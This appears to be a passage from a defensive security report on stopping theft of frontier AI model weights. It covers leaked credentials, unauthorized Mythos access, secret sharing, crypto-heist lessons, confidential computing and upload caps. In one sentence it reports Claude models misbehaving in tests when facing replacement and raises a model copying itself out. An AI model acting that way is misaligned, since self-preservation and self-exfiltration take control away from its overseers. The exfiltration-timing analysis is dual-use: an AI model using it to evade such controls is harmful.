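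University researchers have found similar delays. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of secrets on GitHub. According to SC Magazine, 81 percent of the secrets were still there after about two weeks, and most of the removals came in the first 24 hours. Owners who don't notice a leak within a day apparently tend not to notice it for a long time.

The closest academic check on GitGuardian's retest covers websites instead of GitHub. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about ten million web pages and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including cloud providers, payment companies and OpenAI. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for five years. One belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system.

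The researchers then tried to warn the owners. Of the 1,175 working keys they tracked, 865 still worked two weeks later and 660 (56 percent) still worked after nearly six months. Owners were about twice as likely to delete a key from the page as to cancel it, although a deleted key still works for anyone who has copied it or finds it in a web archive. Some of the keys may not have given access to anything important.

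A credential with an expiry date eventually stops working even if its owner never notices that it leaked. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) found leaked private keys and their certificates in packaged software that developers had shared online. Of the certificates issued by public authorities, 631 were valid when developers added them to the packages, but only 141 were still valid when the researchers downloaded the packages. For access to weights, a company can issue credentials that last minutes or hours. A thief can still use such a credential immediately, but one found later in an old file will no longer work.

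### Leaks at AI companies

The security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets leaked by the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* says that 65 percent of those with a GitHub presence had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. Wiz sells protection against such leaks, and it searched more thoroughly than most scanners do, including deleted copies of projects and employees' personal accounts. Almost half of its warnings to companies either did not reach them or got no answer.

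In one of the leaks, an unnamed company left an access token in a deleted copy of a project. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. A thief with such a token could probably download the weights without breaking any encryption, because the site would treat the download as authorized.

Hugging Face also hosts small applications that run on models. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports 2,934 different tokens in the source code of 3,209 of these applications, even though the site scans for secrets automatically. The company Replicate had left one of its tokens in an official application, and 76 other applications contained it, probably because their developers had built on Replicate's package. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets it stored for these applications,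 and advised users to replace them. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

These studies mostly cover public code and small companies, and a frontier developer presumably keeps the credentials for its best weights somewhere safer. But GitGuardian found that private code repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and that 28 percent of the leaks it handled began outside code, in places like chat and project-tracking tools. An insider, or an AI agent with an employee's permissions, can read many of these sources.

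AI agents also write some of the leaked secrets into code. In 2025, secrets appeared in 3.2 percent of code changes made with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, compared with 1.5 percent for public code as a whole. The gap had closed by December.

### Claude Mythos through a contractor

In April 2026 a few outsiders got access to a restricted frontier model without stealing its weights. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About fifty organizations got access so they could secure their own systems first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

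One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials along with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier addresses.

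Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly avoided using Mythos for hacking, partly to escape notice. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

The group could use Mythos only through Anthropic's machines, so Anthropic could end the access by cancelling the contractor's credentials and changing the address. It could have done nothing about a copy of the weights. But in two weeks a less restrained group could have found many software flaws, and it would still have known about them after losing access.

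Credentials to use a model are also much more widespread than access to its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites the security executive David Lindner, who estimates that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos and calls a leak nearly inevitable. Sharing a login is a much smaller step than stealing weights. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a login in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 95 percent. Lindner also believes that China already had access, but his only evidence is how easily the forum got in.

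### How stored copies add up

A model's weights are stored in more places than the servers that run it. During training, engineers regularly save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. The last checkpoints are nearly as capable as the finished model. Engineers also make backups, test copies and fine-tuned versions. A company that sells its model through several cloud providers may have weights in each provider's data centers.

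Copies of a model's weights can remain after its developer stops selling access to it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists.

The risk from stored copies adds up the same way as the risk from people with access. If each of N copies has the same independent yearly risk r, the chance of losing at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. At an illustrative yearly risk of 0.05 percent per copy, 20 copies have a combined risk of 1 percent a year and 200 copies have 9.5 percent. Real copies are not equally safe, and RAND's list of attack methods includes looking for a less secure copy. A single forgotten copy with a yearly risk of 5 percent, perhaps on a researcher's laptop, adds about as much risk as a hundred copies at 0.05 percent. A company that wants to reduce its copies should therefore start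 with the worst-protected ones, which are often the hardest to find.

Suppose a company introduces four models a year, keeps five copies of each and runs each model for two years. The table compares four ways to handle the retired models, assuming that every model stays dangerous and that the risk per copy never falls.

| What happens after two years | Copies in year 30 | Risk in year 30 | Cumulative: 10 years | 30 years |
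|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company keeps all five copies | 600 | 26% | 42% | 99% |
| Company keeps one copy of each model, in separate places | 152 | 7.3% | 23% | 75% |
| Company keeps one copy of each model, all in one vault | 152 | 2.0% | 18% | 45% |
| Company deletes every copy | 40 | 2.0% | 17% | 45% |

The vault does almost as well as deletion because it counts in the table as a single target, with the same 0.05 percent risk as one ordinary copy, however many models it holds. Consolidation replaces 112 chances of theft with one. A thief would get every retired model, but losing a single dangerous model already counts as catastrophic access. The vault would also attract more attackers than a single old model. Even if that made it five times as risky as an ordinary copy, the thirty-year total would rise only to 48 percent.

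If the company keeps every old copy of its models, the yearly risk keeps rising. Deleting old copies holds the risk at 2 percent but doesn't lower it, because the company still has 40 copies of the models it is running. To make the risk fall, it would have to run its models from fewer places or keep making each copy safer.

### Reasons to keep a copy

Companies keep backups because fire, hardware failure or a mistake can destroy the weights. The first backup provides most of this protection. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being accidentally destroyed in a year, and the company replaces any copy it loses, the chance of losing both of two copies in the same year is 0.01 percent. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.0001 percent. Each copy adds about the same risk of theft, but the fourth and fifth backups add almost no protection. A company that loses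 every copy can also pay to retrain the model.

Old models are also useful to investigators, who may need the exact model that caused an incident, and to researchers, who compare new models with earlier ones. Anthropic also cited safety as a reason for its promise, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement by a newer version. If a model is less likely to copy itself out when it expects its weights to be kept, keeping them could reduce that risk while the stored copy adds to another. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

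Anthropic could keep its promise without leaving copies where engineers can reach them at any time. It could store one or two copies of each retired model offline, encrypted with a key split among several people by a threshold scheme. Customers couldn't use these models and researchers would wait longer for them, but few employees or agents could reach the files.

Companies that want to delete a model have difficulty finding every copy, including those on old backup tapes and at partner sites. If every copy has been encrypted from the start, they can destroy the key instead. This makes all the copies unreadable at once, including forgotten ones and encrypted files that a thief has already taken, as long as nobody can break the cipher.

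Deleting a model by destroying its encryption key works only if nobody has copied the key. GitGuardian analyzed what malicious software had collected from 6,943 computers in a recent attack on developers, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. A company that plans to delete models this way has to keep the keys off ordinary computers from the day it creates them.

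## Splitting and renewing keys

A company that encrypts a retired model faces the same trade-off with the key as with the weights, because each backup guards against loss but gives thieves another target. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses this problem with a threshold scheme, which splits a key into shares so that a set number of holders can rebuild it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

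Shamir starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas in a threshold scheme each scientist keeps a single number.

### How a key becomes five shares

The scheme relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve but two points do not. Suppose the key is 11, and the company wants five holders, any three of whom can recover it. It picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and writes

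q(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²

The key is the value of the curve at x = 0. Holder 1 gets q(1), holder 2 gets q(2), and so on. The scheme keeps only the remainder after dividing each value by a prime number, here 17, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. For example, q(3) is 65, which leaves a remainder of 14. The five shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.

For any quadratic curve, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). Holders 1, 2 and 3 can therefore compute 6 − 9 + 14 = 11, which is the key. Holders 1 and 2 alone know only that the key is q(3) − 3. Since q(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different key, they have learned nothing about the key. Splitting a real 256-bit key works the same way, but with a much larger prime.

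With five holders and a threshold of three, the key survives if any two shares are destroyed, and it stays secret if thieves steal any two. But any three holders who refuse to cooperate can lock everyone out. Shamir notes that a company can give more shares to important people.

### Renewing the shares

A thief could still collect three shares over many years. Shamir pointed out that a company can replace all the shares without changing the key, so that old shares cannot be combined with new ones to recover it. In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed in *Proactive Secret Sharing* how the holders can replace the shares themselves without anyone rebuilding the key.

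At the start of each period, every holder invents a random quadratic curve that equals 0 at x = 0. The holder works out the curve's value for each of the other holders and sends it to them encrypted. Everyone then adds the four values they received, and the one from their own curve, to their old share and erases the old share. All the curves are zero at x = 0, so the key stays the same. Suppose the five random curves add up to 2x + 7x²:

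| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 13 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can still recover the key, because 33 − 3 + 15 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 11. But a thief who stole the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new share of holder 3 would get 6 − 9 + 15 = 12, which is not the key. If a secret has to last five years and the holders renew their shares weekly, the thief has one week instead of five years to steal enough shares.

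Renewal works only if the holders erase their old shares. Three shares from the same week will always produce the key, so a forgotten backup of an old share remains useful to a thief. Herzberg and colleagues also assume that attackers control fewer than half of the holders in any period, and that restarting an infected computer removes the intruder. An intruder who remained after the restart would see each new share as it arrived.

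### Five holders over ten years

Suppose each of the five shares has an independent 1 percent chance of theft every month. Without renewal, the chance that a thief gets a particular share within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. If p is the chance of losing one share, the chance of losing at least three of the five is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which comes to about 84 percent. A single unsplit key with the same 1 percent monthly risk would have a 70 percent chance of theft over the ten years. Splitting a key and never renewing the shares is therefore safer than keeping it whole for a little under six years, and more dangerous after that.

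With monthly renewal, the thief has to steal three shares in the same month. The same formula with p = 0.01 gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 a month, or 0.12 percent over ten years.

This assumes that the thefts are independent. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a common-cause failure that exposes every share, the ten-year risk with monthly renewal rises to 1.3 percent, about nine-tenths of it from the common cause. The table shows what happens if the company then tries to improve on monthly renewal.

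| Arrangement | Ten-year risk if thefts are independent | Ten-year risk with the common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Five holders, no renewal | 84% | 84% |
| Five holders, yearly renewal | 12% | 13% |
| Five holders, monthly renewal | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| Five holders, weekly renewal | 0.006% | 1.2% |
| Nine holders, any five suffice, monthly renewal | 0.00015% | 1.2% |

Without renewal, the yearly risk grows from 1.2 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the tenth, because the thief keeps every share already stolen. Monthly renewal holds the risk constant at about 0.01 percent a year, or 0.13 percent with the common cause included. This is a large gain, but a constant risk still adds up, and at the higher rate the total reaches about 12 percent after a century.

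To keep the yearly risk falling, the company has to keep adding holders, shortening the interval between renewals or making the holders more independent. With a threshold of three, the risk from independent thefts is roughly proportional to the square of the interval, so shortening the interval by 5 percent a year would cut that part of the risk by about 10 percent a year. But the common cause soon makes up nearly all of the risk, and after that only making the holders more independent helps.

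Renewing shares also helps less when intruders stay hidden. If each intruder keeps access for a year, the ten-year risk is at least 12 percent even with weekly renewal, because three intruders only need to have access at the same time. RAND describes intrusions that lasted for years, so this worry is realistic.

### What failed at Ronin and Bybit

The best public evidence on whether key holders are independent comes from cryptocurrency. Whoever controls the right keys can move the money, so companies that guard large sums often require several keys for each transfer. In many of these systems each holder has a complete key instead of a share of one key, but either way a thief has to get enough of them. Missing money is also usually noticed, while a theft of weights might stay hidden.

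Ronin is a network that held money for players of the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. In March 2022 an attacker gained control of five by deceiving one employee. If each validator had an independent 1 percent chance of compromise in a month, the chance of five or more being compromised in the same month would be about 1 in 82 million.

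Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the validators and that the attacker reached them through the employee's access. The fifth belonged to a separate organization, the Axie DAO. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with heavy demand. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still get the fifth signature.

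The attacker took about $625 million. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* reports that nobody noticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw money. Ronin afterward set a target of 21 validators within three months and a long-term goal of more than 100. Adding validators helps only if different organizations run them, because if one company controls a majority, a single intrusion there is still enough to steal the funds.

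The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, although no one stole its signers' keys. At least three signers had to approve each transfer from its offline wallet, and they did so through a website run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that North Korean hackers tricked one of the supplier's developers, took over the developer's computer and used it to change the website's code.

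When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the altered website sent the signer's device a different transaction, one that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The website worked normally for everyone else. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that the signers' devices would have shown the real transaction only as data that people can't easily read. The signers trusted the website and approved the transaction. Adding a fourth or fifth signer who used the same website would have made little difference.

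A company could apply lessons from both cases by adding checks before it releases a key to model weights. Rivas and colleagues propose a separate service that compares each transaction with fixed rules. The Wilson Center proposes delaying large withdrawals, which would have given Bybit time to notice the mistake. A delay is easier for weights than for money, because an exchange has to pay customers promptly, while researchers who need a retired model can probably wait a week.

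### Other ways holders fail together

An attacker can collect approvals over time, just as they can collect stolen shares. In April 2026 the trading platform Drift lost about $285 million after an attacker got two of the five members of its security council to sign harmful transactions in advance. BlockSec (2026) explains that signatures on Drift's network normally expire quickly, but the attacker used a feature that kept these valid indefinitely. A company that renews its shares every month should therefore also make its holders' approvals expire.

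Holders can also fail together because they run the same software. THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, splits each key among a committee of validators who sign jointly without assembling it. According to THORChain, the network makes new keys about every three days, a shorter interval than any in the table above. In May 2026, one malicious validator rebuilt an entire key within that time and took about $10 million.

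The attacker joined the committee like any other member but supplied a deliberately flawed number during setup. According to THORChain, the attacker then made the joint signing fail 864 times over two and a half days. Each failure looked like an ordinary network fault and leaked a little of another member's share. The attack combined three flaws in software that all the validators used. The software's original developer had already fixed all three in newer versions, but THORChain had judged each minor and not upgraded.

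Weak random numbers can also expose a key split among separate holders. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*, reports that a 2021 software update made Coldcard devices, which store Bitcoin keys offline, generate keys in a predictable way. Five years later, thieves worked out the pattern, guessed keys without touching a device, and emptied more than 5,200 addresses. If five holders of a model's key used devices with a similar flaw, a thief might be able to guess their shares. Renewing the shares wouldn't help if the new random numbers were just as predictable.

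Sometimes an attacker can use keys without stealing them, by sending commands to the system that holds them. The exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion in October 2026, in what *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026) calls the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The hackers infected an engineer's computer through a fake job interview and eventually reached an internal service that signs transfers, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) concludes that nobody stole the keys, because Binance's own systems signed every transaction. If holders' computers automatically approve every request from an AI company's servers, an attacker who controls those servers doesn't need to steal key shares.

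These cases don't show how often split keys fail, because nobody has counted the systems that were never robbed. But none of the attackers had to defeat several independent holders. They used a shared administrator at Ronin, a shared website at Bybit and shared software at THORChain. The common cause in the five-holder example is therefore probably the most important part of the risk, and 1 in 10,000 a month may be too low for a badly designed system. An AI company would reduce its risk more by placing shares with separate organizations that use different devices and software than by adding holders inside its own offices.

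### Why a running model is exposed

Shamir imagined a company whose executives sign checks by putting cards into a machine. The machine rebuilds the signing key from three cards, signs the check and destroys the key, so it holds no key to steal between checks. In later systems, including THORChain's, the holders of the key shares sign jointly without ever rebuilding the key.

Neither method protects the weights of a running model. Holders could jointly decrypt the file without rebuilding the key, but the server running the model would still hold readable weights, and an attacker who took it over could copy them without any key shares. Splitting the key mainly protects backups, retired models and copies in transit. For a model in use, a company has to rely on other controls, such as confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside the processor.

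In principle, a group of computers could run a model without any of them having the complete weights, if each held only a share of every weight. To add two shared numbers, each computer just adds its own shares, as in the renewal step. Multiplying them usually requires the computers to exchange messages, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every token it produces. Homomorphic encryption, another approach, allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but each step takes far more computation.

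Both approaches have been very slow. In a system called PUMA, three computers hold shares of the weights and of the user's text. Researchers at Ant Group reported in 2023 that PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights. At that speed, a thousand-token answer would take three and a half days. A system a thousand times faster would still need five minutes for the answer, and frontier models are much larger than LLaMA-7B.

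THOR, a homomorphic encryption system published in 2025, took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to analyze a short text with BERT-base, which has only about 110 million weights. THOR encrypts only the user's text. Most research in this area aims to protect customers' data from the company that runs the model, so the company's server still has readable weights. Encrypting the weights as well would require more computation.

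Even if running a model on homomorphically encrypted weights were fast, its answers would come out encrypted, and a person or machine would have to decrypt each one. An attacker who could get that person or machine to decrypt anything could submit the encrypted weights instead of an answer. The company would have to split the decryption key and make the holders check that each submission really was an answer. Bybit's signers faced the same problem of verifying what they were approving.

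### How ciphers age

If a key can be rebuilt only from three shares, a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key, and no future computer or mathematical discovery can change that. The cipher that protects the weights file has no such guarantee, and if someone breaks it, a thief can read a stolen file without any shares.

The messages that holders exchange during renewal can also become readable, because holders usually protect them with public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. A thief who had recorded all the messages could then work out how much each renewal added to each share, bring old shares up to date, and combine shares stolen years apart. In the five-holder example, this could raise the ten-year risk from 0.12 percent back toward 84 percent.

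One version of the scheme by Herzberg and colleagues publishes a number calculated from the key so that holders can check their shares. Ordinary computers can't recover the key from this number, but a large quantum computer could. Herzberg and colleagues also describe a version in which an attacker can learn nothing about the key from the published numbers, even with unlimited computing power. A company that expects to guard weights for decades should use that version.

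No one knows when such a quantum computer will exist, but the estimated size of the machine needed has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a common public-key method, would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million. The reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, so a cipher can become weaker even without better hardware.

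NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, one for exchanging keys and two for digital signatures. A company can adopt them right away for new messages between its key holders, and it has good reason to hurry, because every renewal under the old methods gives a thief more to record. Researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in the new methods than in the ones they replace, so many engineers use an old and a new method together, which forces an attacker to break both.

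AI may also speed up the search for weaknesses, though THORChain's experience suggests that the models still needed expert help in mid-2026. The network's security team tried to reproduce the May attack with the most advanced AI models available. Although the team already had the compromised shares and knew where to look, two expert cryptographers had to work around the clock with the models to make the attack work. AI review also failed to protect the Maya Protocol, another cryptocurrency network. Its founder said that neither a security firm nor Anthropic's model Fable 5 had caught the six bugs that a thief combined to steal $1.76 million, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again*.

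These were flaws in particular programs, which a company can fix. A mathematical break in a standard cipher would be worse, because it would expose stolen files from every company that used the cipher. A company can reduce this risk by encrypting its weights twice, with two unrelated ciphers and separate keys. If each cipher had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being broken each year, a stolen file encrypted once would have about a 3 percent chance of becoming readable within thirty years, and a file encrypted twice about 0.09 percent. The risk for the file encrypted twice could be higher, because one mathematical discovery might break both ciphers.

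A company could split the weights themselves instead of the key, so that its stored copies would not depend on a cipher. One or two shares would then reveal nothing about the weights, however much mathematics or computing improved. Each share would be as large as the original file, so a two-terabyte model split among five holders would need ten terabytes of storage, and the holders would have to send each other about 40 terabytes at every renewal. A company could afford this for a few retired models. To protect the transfers from anyone recording them, the holders would still need to encrypt them or send disks by courier.

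## Hardware that keeps weights from leaving

Hardware can make the weights of a running model hard to remove, even for someone who takes over the server. A company can isolate the servers and limit how fast data leaves them, or use chips that hide their memory from the rest of the machine. Engineers have also proposed a sealed device that would run a model but have no command for reading out the weights.

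### The weight enclave

The draft SL5 standard begins with a network that has no connection to the internet. The network can cover several sites, such as a data center and an office in another city. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the dangerous models and the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run, fine-tune or study a model. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves.

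Signed code, prompts and training data go into an enclave, and answers and experimental results come out. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded racks, because electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. They ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms.

Running only signed code is not enough to keep the weights in. An attacker who controls the host computer could run several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks data. Current AI chips can't prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either having the chip check that operations run in an approved sequence or having the company allow only larger programs verified as a whole.

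The standard therefore adds a physical cap on outgoing data. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how many bytes can leave each second, whatever the software inside is doing. This works only if the weights are much larger than the data the enclave needs to send out. Some companies already limit outgoing data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, mention that such limits are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, a set of security measures for its more dangerous models. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, considers restricting fast outgoing connections the main challenge in reaching level 3.

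### How long two terabytes take to leave

The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. Dean uses 2 terabytes as the size of a frontier model's weights. Copying them out would take 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, and over six years at 10 kilobytes a second. Compressing the weights shortens these times, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

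A thief probably can't use the whole connection, because customers and staff would notice if ordinary answers stopped. If only a tenth of the capacity is available, the theft takes ten times as long. But a company that runs the same model in ten enclaves has ten connections. A thief who broke into all ten could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in 2.3 days instead of 23, so the company has to set the cap for all its enclaves together.

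The standard leaves the level of the cap as an open question. The right number will also change. Dean expects frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as AI-run research makes them more efficient. If an equally dangerous model needed only 200 gigabytes, a cap of 1 megabyte a second would delay a thief by just over two days.

The upload cap limits only what leaves over the network. Someone could still carry the weights out on a disk, so physical searches and the two-person rule matter as much as network limits. An attacker who has taken over the machines can also run the model there without removing the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal for such caps, lists this as a remaining concern but describes it as much less bad than losing the weights.

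### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a company run a model on a machine whose operating system and administrators it doesn't trust. The weights and prompts arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted. The processor works on the decrypted data in a protected area that other software on the machine can't reach.

Before sending the decryption key, the company needs evidence that the machine is genuine and is running the right program. It gets this through attestation:

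1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it is loading.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that depends on its secret.
4. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the fingerprint against its list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the company's server releases the decryption key.

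*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check of two reports, one from the main processor and one from the AI chip. The links between the main processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips, are also encrypted.

The company still has to trust the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, lists what a user has to assume: that nobody put a backdoor in the silicon, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, and that the firmware has no exploitable flaws. The user also has to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. Attestation shows only which code the chip loaded, so an approved program that has a flaw will still pass.

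*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the AI chip controls who may read its memory but does not encrypt the contents, because it has to read the weights for every token and decrypting them each time would be too slow. This protects the weights from other software, but someone able to probe the memory itself could find them unencrypted for as long as the model is in service. Every machine involved also has to support the technology, since one unprotected machine defeats the protection. *CloakLM* puts the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 percent and says that most models run without this protection.

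Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial chips fall short of SL5. On Blackwell, the isolation of the AI chip's memory and the checking of its code both depend on the main processor, so compromising that processor undermines the AI chip too. The standard calls for AI chips that control their own memory and block access even from a compromised host. It also notes that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that manufacturers promise to resist, exclude physical attacks. Outsiders can't easily look for further gaps in Nvidia's system, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study, describes as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

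### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In 2025 several groups of researchers showed that physical attacks are cheap, so manufacturers can no longer argue that they are too expensive to worry about. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two attacks in which researchers connected devices costing between $50 and $1,000 to a server's memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did the same to newer Intel and AMD servers for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. On RAND's scale, the cost has fallen from a crime syndicate's budget to an amateur's.

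Access is a bigger obstacle than money. An attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack then takes about three minutes, so a technician alone with a server might have enough time.

Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine with every security update installed and extracted the key its processor uses to authenticate attestation reports, which let them forge reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection.

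Forgery threatens even companies whose own buildings are secure. If a company's server releases the decryption key to any genuine, updated chip, a thief can attack a chip somewhere else, steal the key it uses to prove it is genuine, and vouch for a fake machine without entering the data center. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the owner issue a certificate for each of its processors' identity numbers and release secrets only to processors on that list. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The list does not protect against attacks on the company's own machines, so the company still depends on guards and locks.

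Neither AMD nor Intel treats these attacks as a defect to repair. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a product meant to protect one cloud customer from another, but an AI company facing a state that can bribe a technician needs protection from physical attacks too.

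### The secure weight module

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key on request but never reveal it. A secure weight module would protect a model's weights in the same way. It would take in prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. It could also erase the weights if someone tried to open it.

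*AI Security Priorities* outlines a design in which the weights sit in a store that can be written only once. Prompts, intermediate results and answers use a separate memory, and the fixed connections between the two give the weights no path into it. The chip can perform only the operations needed to run a model. It has no operating system or drivers, and an independent monitor raises an alarm if the chip does anything else. Today's confidential computing relies on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it fails. A module with so few parts would also be more realistic to verify formally.

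Nobody has built a hardware security module that encloses the equivalent of a full AI chip. Existing modules contain fairly simple circuits for encryption. *AI Security Priorities* ranked the larger device eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, so if work began at the end of 2026, that part would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The complete module is probably several years from production.

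Limiting what the device's answers reveal may be harder than making it tamper-resistant. Every answer reveals a little about the weights, and no one yet has a theory for calculating how much. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a bank's hardware security module can safely perform on a key, and *AI Security Priorities* finds no equivalent body of work for AI models. The device could give less detailed answers, add noise to them or monitor for suspicious patterns of questions. None of these would reliably stop distillation, because a rival can train a model on any answers that are good enough to sell.

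The module also has to work at scale. A model of several terabytes would need many modules, with protected links between them. The target is a performance loss of less than 10 percent. Engineers need a way to update the firmware without creating a vulnerability, and someone has to hold the keys that prove a module is genuine. The manufacturer holds those keys for current chips, so one company could undermine everyone's protection.

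Even a perfect module would protect the weights for only part of a model's life. The proposed chip only runs finished models, so training would take place on ordinary AI chips. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would also still need to read its weights. A company would have to keep an enclave for that work.

### A slow leak still needs someone watching

A data cap gives defenders time, which is worth something only if they use it. Suppose monitors have the same chance d of discovering a theft on each day that it continues. The chance that a thief finishes unnoticed after T days is

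(1 − d)ᵀ

The table gives this chance for 2 terabytes of weights.

| Chance of discovery each day | 1 megabyte a second (23 days) | 100 kilobytes a second (231 days) | 10 kilobytes a second (6.3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 79% | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 79% | 10% |
| Nobody is watching | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The years-long intrusions that RAND describes match the third row. If an intruder stays hidden for two years on average, the chance of discovery is about 0.14 percent a day, and a cap of 1 megabyte a second gives almost no protection. Only the lowest cap helps much. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to protect the weights even when nobody detects the attempt, but it does so only if the theft would take longer than the model stays dangerous.

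Lowering the cap on the outbound data rate reduces risk faster, and with less work, than most other controls. Each halving doubles the time a thief needs, which squares the chance of finishing unnoticed. A 10 percent chance becomes 1 percent after one halving and 0.01 percent after two. The gain is smaller in practice, because a slower leak is harder to spot and a thief who finds the cable too slow will turn to disks or bribery. Lowering the cap cannot bring the total risk below the risk from those other routes.

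Redwood Research proposes regularly rearranging a model's weights so that a slow thief has to start over. Many of the numbers in a model can change places without affecting its answers, as long as the company rearranges everything connected to them in the same way. If the company shuffles them every week, pieces of the file stolen in different weeks no longer fit together directly. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could take only about 0.6 terabytes of the 2-terabyte file before the next shuffle. The idea resembles share renewal but lacks its mathematical guarantee, because a thief might work out how to undo the shuffle.

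### Flaws that no update can fix

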